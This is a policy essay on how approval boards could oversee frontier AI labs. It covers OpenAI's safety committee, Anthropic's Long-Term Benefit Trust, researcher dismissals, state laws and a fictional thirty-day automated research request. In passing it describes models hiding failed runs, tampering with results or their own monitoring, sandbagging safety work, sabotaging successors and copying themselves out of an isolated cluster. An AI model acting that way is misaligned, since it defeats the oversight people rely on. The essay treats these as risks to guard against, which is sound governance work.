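OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee had examined the safety tests of o1, an early reasoning model, before its launch. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company met certain conditions. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. There seems to be no public record of the committee stopping a model, whereas investigators could work out from Coast IRB's files how rarely that board rejected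 a proposal.

OpenAI has since described more checks at earlier stages. Its November 2026 post on managing frontier risk requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The post also introduced safety cases, which the company had been calling for in September. OpenAI had already paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

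A safety case would give an approval board a written argument to challenge, and a quick halt would let the board refuse consent in the middle of a run and have the refusal take effect. But the developer's staff write the safety case, so the board would need people who could find flaws in it and a way to hear from employees who disagreed with it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the design as outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets its five trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors. At first they could elect one of the five directors, and the number was to rise to a majority as time passed and the company raised more money. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*,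 the arrangements are meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company.

Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms. The lawyers say this lets trustees re-evaluate one another often, but it also lets them drop an awkward colleague within months. Oversight Board members, by contrast, serve three-year terms and can normally expect renewal.

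The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need for their purpose. Anthropic may refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or because the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. The trust's stock carries no economic rights and pays no dividends, so the trust appears to depend on the company for its funding. Nothing public suggests that the trust has an endowment like the one Meta gave its board.

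The trust can fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. In early October 2026 it had filled only three, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026). The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run the company, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected. The trust's appointees were therefore half of the board, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would normally break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the empty seat.

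Accounts differ on what else the trust can do. A *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that it can block important decisions. The published documents describe a weaker power. Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and the trust can then try to stop them through the directors it elected. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic's listing documents explicitly deny the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management.

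The trust has also lost much of its technical expertise. Two of its first trustees, Christiano and Jason Matheny, specialized in AI safety. By May 2024 both had left and nobody had replaced them, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The current chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. When Anthropic announced a more recent trustee, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Shah welcomed him for his background in law, governance and international affairs. The company's board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Neither is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan has taken more than 35 medicines through development and regulatory approval.

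### Who can overrule the trust

The lawyers who designed the trust included what they called a failsafe, which allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow over time, but Anthropic did not disclose its size. The trust agreement was still secret in early October 2026, and loops found no override in the company's certificate of incorporation, so the mechanism was presumably in the agreement.

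Anthropic's move to the stock market changed who holds the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, created a single Class F share for a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many shares Anthropic sells to the public. The founders can use it to elect any director except the trust's. Employees received another class of stock with votes on a few matters.

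Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule Anthropic's trust if they act together. The trust would become the main power at the company only after enough founders had left. The directors would then move to staggered three-year terms, which would make a sudden takeover harder.

This arrangement protects Anthropic from impatient investors, who might otherwise have used the override to remove a cautious trust. The founders and staff may well care more about safety than the average shareholder, but an approval board would be judging their work. If the trust's directors refused a training run that the founders and most of the staff wanted, those same people might be able to change the trust. University officials have no such power over a study that their ethics board has refused.

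Anthropic's legal status as a public benefit corporation adds little oversight. The company must balance profit against the public good, but experts told the Associated Press that it has wide leeway to decide how to measure the benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)).

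### Whether either body must approve automated AI research

Neither company appears to require its safety body's consent before AI agents take over more of its research. OpenAI's committee oversees both the development and the release of models. However, its most clearly stated power is to halt a release, and a developer can use a model to build the next one without releasing it.

Anthropic has at least defined a threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company crosses it in either of two cases:

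- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. The comparison is with both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI.

Doubling here means two years of progress in one. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, the yearly gain would be 81-fold. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the historical rate is close to this threshold, though progress on benchmark tasks may speed up more than research as a whole. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

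For this threshold, the policy sets out plans for better security, logs of all critical development work, tests of Claude's behaviour and published risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outsider. None of these is a vote on whether the research may go ahead. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but will not commit to them on its own, because less careful rivals might then set the pace of development. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough, a role close to that of an approval board.

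The trust does have to approve, along with the board of directors, if Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because a model adds little to the risk that other developers are already creating, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This is a real power of consent, and it could apply to development as well as release. But if Anthropic concludes that the risk is low in absolute terms, it doesn't need the trust's approval, so this too relies on self-classification.

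Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers, and it receives regular briefings (Anthropic). The power to approve reviewers may turn out to be the most useful. Factories in Gujarat got false reports from auditors they had picked themselves. Anthropic still proposes the reviewers, but it can no longer choose a lenient one without the trust's approval.

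Any trustee who wanted to stop automated AI research would be opposing the company's business plan. Mowshowitz reads the listing documents as making recursive self-improvement the core of that plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The company can still restrain itself in other ways. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November its chief executive announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. But a pause on general release does not by itself stop the company from using its newest models for AI research in its own laboratories.

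### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council, which its co-founder Shane Legg leads. The company's own leaders run both councils, so the councils resemble a plant review committee more than an approval board. Meta's Oversight Board has no say over how Meta trains its models. When Meta published a framework for its most capable models in 2025, it left decisions about their risks to senior managers.

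### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

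Part of the dispute concerns METR, the outside evaluator. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

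Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A developer does have secrets to protect, and an employee who sent an evaluator the details of a training method or a way around a model's safeguards could do harm even with good intentions. But if the company alone decides what counts as sensitive, it can also use the rules to control what evaluators learn, and employees may stay silent about anything the rules might cover.

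On its first case, an approval board would face the same problem as the regulators at Davis-Besse and Texas A&M, who lacked information that staff already had. The board could reduce this risk by agreeing with the developer in advance on what employees may tell it and its evaluators, and by keeping open a channel that managers do not monitor. If the developer accused an employee of telling the board too much, someone outside the company should decide whether that was true. Otherwise the developer could punish staff for answering the board's questions.

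### Two boards that collapsed

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. More than two thousand employees soon signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had advised on anything. The company had chosen the members without deciding whom they should represent, and it could end the council whenever it chose.

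The AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted longer. In 2019 Axon followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on the cameras. In 2022 the board voted against a small trial of Taser-armed drones for the police. Weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for use in schools. Members had urged the company to hold back. Nine of them, a majority of the board, resigned, and Axon paused the project.

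The resignations from Axon's board worked in a way, since the company stopped. But members can resign only once, and those who stay are likely to be the ones who objected least. The board had also worked well for years on questions where the company gave up little by following its advice.

### Proposals that borrow from older bodies

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats failures like these as design problems. A company has to decide what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it gets. The paper lists options for each choice and discusses how they would affect the board's ability to reduce risk. A board could oversee model releases, for example. It could also receive reports from whistleblowers, which might have helped in the dispute at OpenAI. The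 paper cites the Oversight Board as one example of an external structure.

The list of choices is useful because the choices depend on one another. For example, a board with binding powers but no access to the technical staff would have to base its decisions on guesses. The drawback is that the company makes the choices, so a developer can pick the weaker option each time and still say truthfully that it followed the literature.

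Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Oversight Board, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that AI developers should set up independent bodies with irrevocable funding. Members would come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and be removable only for cause. They would publish their reasons, and the company would have to respond publicly to both binding decisions and advice. The body would apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law.

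Anthropic's trust falls well short of this. Yoshino and Lemos call it nearly opaque and object to the secret agreement, the one-year terms and the shareholders' override. The trustees do sometimes address the public, as in their closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), but that commentary is not a reasoned ruling on a particular model.

The two authors have a stake in the Oversight Board's reputation, though they call it a work in progress. Some of its features would work poorly for a board that approves risky AI development. Even irrevocable funding eventually runs out. Human rights law helps a board weigh free speech against the harm a post might do, but it offers little guidance on whether a 1% chance that a model will sabotage its successor is acceptable. A published explanation of why a model is too dangerous might help someone misuse it, so a board would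 have to redact some of its decisions, as biosafety committees do with their minutes.

Speed is another difficulty. The Oversight Board aims to rule within 90 days, whereas OpenAI's autumn pause lasted 11 days. Yoshino and Lemos favour boards partly because legislators are slow. A board for AI developers would need rules for urgent cases, and probably members who did little other work.

Caputo would put the independence deeper inside the company, in the teams that test a developer's models. He would protect them from managers much as some American agencies are partly protected from the president. At the Federal Reserve, the central bank, governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank earns its own income from government securities. Under Caputo's proposal, the board of directors would ratify the testing teams' appointments, managers could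 not remove them at will, and their pay would come from a fund that did not depend on the company's growth. This would address the weakness he found at OpenAI, where the directors relied on people the chief executive had appointed.

He acknowledges that protected teams would slow decisions and use money that could otherwise go into beneficial products. He also notes that American courts have become less willing to accept independent agencies. Their rulings concern the president's powers and would not stop a private company from protecting its own staff. But the rulings rest partly on the idea that somebody accountable should be in charge, and the same complaint would arise if a safety team with guaranteed jobs made a wrong decision.

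A harder problem is that a developer's leaders can usually rewrite the company's own rules, whereas a president cannot alone repeal the protections that Congress created for the agencies. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman because it believed he had not been consistently candid with the directors. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. Caputo takes this as a warning that good institutions may not be enough, and he thinks AI developers would need outside regulation even if they adopted everything he proposes.

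## One AI research request taken through the four procedures

In this fictional request, an AI developer wants to let a model spend thirty days designing and running training experiments for its own successor. Agents at the leading companies already do smaller pieces of this work. The model would choose each experiment, write the code, start the run and use the result to decide what to try next, all on a cluster of chips with no internet connection. Two engineers would read a daily summary and could halt the work, but they would not approve individual experiments. Afterwards, researchers would build the most promising changes into the training of the next model.

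The table shows how this request would move through each of the four procedures if the developer had adopted that body's rules and applied them to training experiments instead of posts, microbes, patients or reactor parts. The rules for the nuclear committees are the NRC's older model licence terms.

| | Oversight Board | Biosafety committee | Research ethics board | Nuclear committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
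| Does the request reach them? | Only if the developer refers it | Yes, unless the lead scientist judges it exempt | No, unless it uses data about identifiable people | Yes, if the developer's engineers recognise it as a new kind of test |
| What do they receive? | A case history and the developer's reasons | A signed description of the work and the planned containment | A study plan covering risks to participants and their consent | A written comparison with the safety report |
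| Who decides? | A panel of five members | The committee, plus NIH if no category covers the work | The full board, or one member if the risk is minimal | The plant manager, on the plant committee's advice |
| How long does it take? | Up to 30 days if urgent, otherwise about 180 | Usually weeks, with no federal deadline | Days to months, with no federal deadline | Days, or often many months if the regulator must approve |
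| What does a refusal do? | The developer must reverse one decision within seven days | The work may not start | The work may not start, and managers cannot overrule the board | The manager may go ahead but must report the disagreement |
| Who can stop the work midway? | The developer | The committee, and often the biosafety officer | The board | Control room staff and the regulator |
| Where does it fail? | Timing | Classifying the hazard | Deciding whose risks count | Finding a baseline to compare with |

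### The Oversight Board would rule too late

Nobody outside the company would know about this experiment, so the developer would have to refer it. Even on the Oversight Board's 30-day fast track, the developer could go ahead while the members deliberated. If it started the experiment on the day of the referral, it could receive the ruling on the day the experiment ended. The co-chairs can also fast-track a case without a request, but only if Meta consents.

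If the ruling then went against the developer, it could do little except discard the results, and a similar experiment the next month would be a new case. A policy advisory opinion would come before the experiment but would not bind the developer.

The Oversight Board explains its decisions much better than biosafety committees, whose minutes rarely give as much detail. A panel can consult outside experts and ask campaign groups for briefs. The other members then read the draft decision, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. The published ruling includes the reasoning of members who disagreed. If a board reviewed requests for automated AI research this way, outsiders could learn which risks its members had weighed and where they had disagreed.

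### A biosafety committee would have no hazard class to apply

A biosafety committee would see the request before the experiment started, unless the lead scientist judged it exempt, and would have to decide how dangerous the work was. For microbes, scientists have agreed on four risk groups, based on how severe the disease is and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. A member reviewing work with a known virus can look up its group. No such list exists for AI models, and the successor in this request has not been built yet.

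Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, proposed filling this gap with AI risk groups numbered 1 to 4. Group 1 would contain programs that do not threaten the welfare or decision-making of people or animals, such as software that adjusts a game to a player's predicted performance. Jordan compared ethics boards, animal research committees and biosafety committees, and thought biosafety committees were probably the best model because they review the research with the greatest scientific uncertainty. Local committees would send the riskiest projects to a federal one. NIH had a 15-member panel with a similar role, which held public hearings on difficult DNA experiments until 2019.

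The thirty-day request would be hard to place in one of Jordan's groups. A reviewer who considered only the isolated cluster might choose group 1, while one who considered what the successor might be able to do could choose group 4. Jordan wanted clear groups because vague ones lead committees to treat similar projects very differently. The Institute for Security and Technology is working with developers, evaluators and government bodies to define risk thresholds for self-improving systems, but a committee could not use them yet.

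The request still could not go ahead without a class, because a biosafety committee has to wait for NIH to set the containment for uncategorised work. No federal agency has that job for AI, so the same rule would block the request indefinitely, along with most other new training methods. Developers would soon press for a broad exempt category, and the self-classification problem would return.

Containment also suits microbes better than it suits this experiment. A laboratory can keep a virus in a locked freezer after the study ends, but the developer is running its experiment to build the results into a model that millions of people may use. A committee could approve excellent containment for the thirty days and have no say over what happened afterward.

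Still, a biosafety officer would inspect the cluster to confirm that it has no internet connection, a valuable check that the other procedures might omit. The lapse that led to OpenAI's September pause is a good reason not to rely on the developer's word.

### An ethics board would leave out most of the risk

An ethics board would probably return the request without reviewing it, because the experiment has no human subjects. If the training data included conversations with identifiable users, the board might review the risk to their privacy, but not the risk that the successor would be dangerous. Ethics boards have trouble reviewing AI research even in medicine, where the people at risk are often patients. *Governing AI-driven health research* (2021) analysed the difficulties these boards face in companies and universities and recommended ways to adapt the boards.

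Widening the definition of a human subject would not be enough. Under section 46.111 of the Common Rule, a board weighs the risks to subjects against the expected benefits, including the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Under the same section, the board should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge. In the thirty-day request, nearly all the danger comes from applying the knowledge, since the results will shape the successor. The board would therefore count the knowledge as a benefit and ignore the harm that using it might cause.

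The exclusion is useful because it stops members from refusing a study because they dislike what its findings might mean for public policy. An approval board for AI would need similar protection, or members could block a training run because they expected it to eliminate jobs. The board's rules could name the long-range effects members may consider, such as a loss of human control over the successor, and exclude the rest.

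If the request did fall within its remit, an ethics board would have the firmest control over it, because the board has a one-way veto and can suspend approval midway. Large drug trials often add a separate group of experts who read the interim results and can recommend stopping early, under rules everyone agreed on before the trial began. A developer could copy this by having outside reviewers read the model's logs on days 7, 14 and 21. The reviewers might end the experiment if the model had concealed a failed run or interfered with its own monitoring.

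### Nuclear committees would have no baseline

The request is most likely to trigger a review under the nuclear procedure, because the 50.59 test covers changes to equipment and also experiments not described in the safety report. Engineers would then have to judge whether the experiment would more than minimally increase the frequency of any accident in the report. They can estimate this for a pump because the industry has decades of records on pump failures, but nobody has comparable records of how often models sabotage their successors while working unsupervised.

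Without a safety report, the test could give whichever answer the engineer wanted. A lenient engineer could argue that the experiment makes no accident in the report worse, because the report contains none. A strict one could argue that any accident would be of a type the report does not consider. Every experiment would then need a licence amendment from a regulator, but no American regulator licenses AI training.

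A developer's safety case might eventually serve as the missing report. However, a nuclear operator has to justify departures from a report that the regulator has accepted. Comparing an experiment with the safety case would be much less useful if the developer could write the safety case itself and revise it whenever an experiment did not fit.

Licensed operators at nuclear plants can shut down a reactor without asking senior management, and automatic systems can do so in seconds. In the thirty-day experiment, the two engineers could have the same authority to stop the work, and software could stop it if the model used more computing power than planned or tried to reach an outside network. A committee that meets once a month could set the limits, but it would need these controls to keep up with a model that starts new runs every hour.

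### How far models advance during a review

Under any of the four procedures, the model under review may be out of date before the review is finished. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It reports that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks. If the trend continues, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(d/110) over a review of d days.

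| Length of the review | Growth in task length | Where 27 hours would end up |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2-fold | 33 hours |
| 60 days | 1.5-fold | 39 hours |
| 90 days | 1.8-fold | 48 hours |
| 180 days, a slow Oversight Board case | 3.1-fold | 84 hours |

A month's review therefore seems manageable, but a board that took as long as the Oversight Board can take would be judging a model well behind the best ones. Approvals that stay valid for too long would be a worse problem than slow reviews. NIH's draft biosafety policy would let an approval last three years, which is enough time for ten doublings, or roughly thousandfold growth. The trend may well break before then, but a board could avoid relying on that by approving one named model and requiring the developer to apply again before substituting a stronger one.

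The growth figures are less precise than the arithmetic makes them look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models. This unevenness matters more for judging past progress than for judging the next 90 days, because the best models are now far beyond that range.

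Benchmark progress may also overstate progress in a laboratory. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with OpenAI's data on work its researchers delegated. At an 80% success rate, the projected task length was 33 times the length OpenAI observed, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than projected between June and October.

The gap may be especially wide for work like that in the thirty-day request, which involves deciding what to try. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A model that codes that well but chooses experiments that poorly might waste most of its thirty days. A board should not treat this weakness as a safeguard, though,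 because the developer would be making the request believing that the model could do the job.

### Secrets and a shortage of reviewers

Universities usually want to publish the research that their committees approve, whereas AI developers treat their training methods as some of their most valuable secrets. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that AI research would be automated almost entirely out of public view. A board could see the research, but it might not be able to tell the public why it had approved the request.

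METR's work at Anthropic offers a partial solution. Anthropic said it redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove information that could help other developers move faster. But METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where they still have to trust METR's judgement.

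Jordan suggested a public register of AI research projects, modelled on clinical trial registers. Drug companies list their trials even though they also have secrets to protect. An entry for the thirty-day request could give the dates, the conditions of approval and the name of the model without describing any experiments.

Finding reviewers would be harder. When Illinois was debating compulsory audits, the trade group CCIA argued that no credible system of independent AI auditors existed yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions. CCIA represents technology companies and had reason to want a delay, but independent auditors are in short supply because so many experts in the field have worked for a few developers. Jordan expected AI systems might one day help review AI research, but METR's experience with AI-designed evaluations suggests these systems cannot yet replace the people who work out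 what to test.

### Mistakes that cannot be reversed

Meta can restore a post that it wrongly removed, and stopping a drug trial that goes wrong at least protects the people who have not yet taken the drug. A refusal halfway through the thirty-day experiment might achieve less. If someone had already stolen the model, or the model had copied itself to computers outside the cluster, the developer could not recall it. If the engineers found on day 20 that the model had been tampering with results, they might not know when the tampering began, so they would have to distrust everything the model had produced.

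A board could reduce this second risk by requiring the developer to keep complete logs and withhold all results until reviewers had checked them. Someone outside the project would then have examined any changes before the developer used them to train the successor. AI models can also do worse work on safety tasks without disclosing it, which weakens any evidence they help produce for the board.

### What a refusal would cost the developer

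The financial pressure on the board would be greater than in any of the four precedents. Anthropic has delayed the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Its chief executive, Amodei, called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A 60-day review would take longer than six weeks. An idle reactor is also expensive, but its owner does not usually lose its position in the industry by waiting two months.

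The possible rewards are also enormous. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had been promoting a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell its shares. A member who refused the thirty-day request might face anger from executives, employees with shares, and investors who had been counting on the next model. Secure funding and fixed terms would help the member resist that pressure, but the company could still go ahead without approval, so the board would need an outside enforcer.

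### What the state laws would do about the request

No American state requires a developer to get consent for such an experiment, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they govern internal use of their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. By default, developers send the state summaries of the risks from internal use once every three months, so a thirty-day experiment could be over before the state learned of it. The bill text hosted by the law firm Sidley exempts these summaries from public records law, so outsiders would not learn of it either.

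Legislators weakened SB 53 before they passed it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. If a contractor monitoring the thirty-day experiment saw the model nearly escape, the developer might not have to report it, and the contractor would have less protection for speaking up.

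New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Officials could therefore hear about an accident while the experiment is still running, but only if the developer recognises and reports it. Neither state requires an annual outside audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

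Illinois will require outside audits under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From January 2028, large developers must retain an independent third party to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reports that the auditors will check whether developers have kept their own safety commitments. This improves on California's approach, but the developers will hire the auditors, much as factories in Gujarat did under the old system. An annual audit would also probably examine the thirty-day experiment months after it had ended.

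The three laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They could give an approval board some of the legal force that the Oversight Board lacks. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If the framework barred any model from running research on its successor without the board's consent, a developer that went ahead after a refusal would be breaking the law. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could check whether the developer had followed the board's decision.

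This route has two weaknesses. A $1 million fine is small compared with the cost of frontier training, and the developer can drop the board's veto by amending its framework. California does require it to publish a materially changed framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

### A waiting period and a power to block training

Amodei's November 2026 plan for federal legislation would go much further. Parekh (2026) summarises its main powers in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. Developers would have to assess every frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. A government agency, or third parties it licensed, would test the models, and the government could block internal training runs as well as releases. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares the plan's embedded evaluators to on-site bank examiners. He thinks the power to block training would come close to requiring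 developers to have a licence to train.

With that power, the agency could take the hard cases, which have no regulator to go to when the nuclear procedure is applied to AI. It would not have to review every experiment, because a company's board could handle the thirty-day request under limits the agency had approved, and refer it to the agency if the model had crossed a capability threshold. The agency would still need to set those thresholds. Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

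The plan also includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. If the model in the thirty-day request were new, the developer would have to wait or run the experiment with its previous model, which it could do at once. The wait would end on a fixed date, whether or not anyone had found the new model safe. A board could use the time for its review, but the waiting period would not replace the board's consent.

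Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself, as an experiment. The gap between this and the wait Amodei recommends for everyone reflects pressure on developers from investors and rivals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh's companion post, *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*, explains that Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during those 14 days. By METR's trend, task length grows by only about 9% in that time. Few boards could review the thirty-day request properly in 14 days unless they already knew the model well.

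Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays were short because companies would continue their research with the last model they had deployed, which would be only slightly worse. The figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how AI research speeds up, but the reasoning does not. A board that controlled only the newest AI model would leave the developer free to do much the same work with the previous one.

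*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, by the mathematician Häggström (2026), objects that the company should stop altogether. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

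Courts could also act as enforcers. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but adds that liability is not enough on its own. A lawsuit comes after the harm, so the threat of one would deter a developer only from accidents that it expected to survive and be sued over.

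It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. Democrats will control Congress from January, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

### Whether the rules would protect the leading companies

Critics suspect that leading developers want regulation because it would keep competitors out. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Particle News reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about its effects on open-source work.

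The objection is stronger for some rules than for others. A safety case or an audit may cost a newcomer nearly as much as it costs a large company, although the Illinois law reduces this problem by exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Capability thresholds could do more to protect incumbents. A company that had passed a threshold before the law took effect could keep selling its model, while a challenger would need permission to train an equally capable one. Legislators could prevent this by applying the thresholds to models already in use.

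A waiting period would probably favour the leader least, because a rival with a slightly weaker model could catch up while the leader waited. But it would be a serious problem for developers that let anyone download their models. Such a developer could wait 90 days before using a new model in its own research, but it could not make anyone else wait after publishing the model. To comply fully, it might have to delay publication, which would give its customers more reason to buy from a company that keeps its models private.
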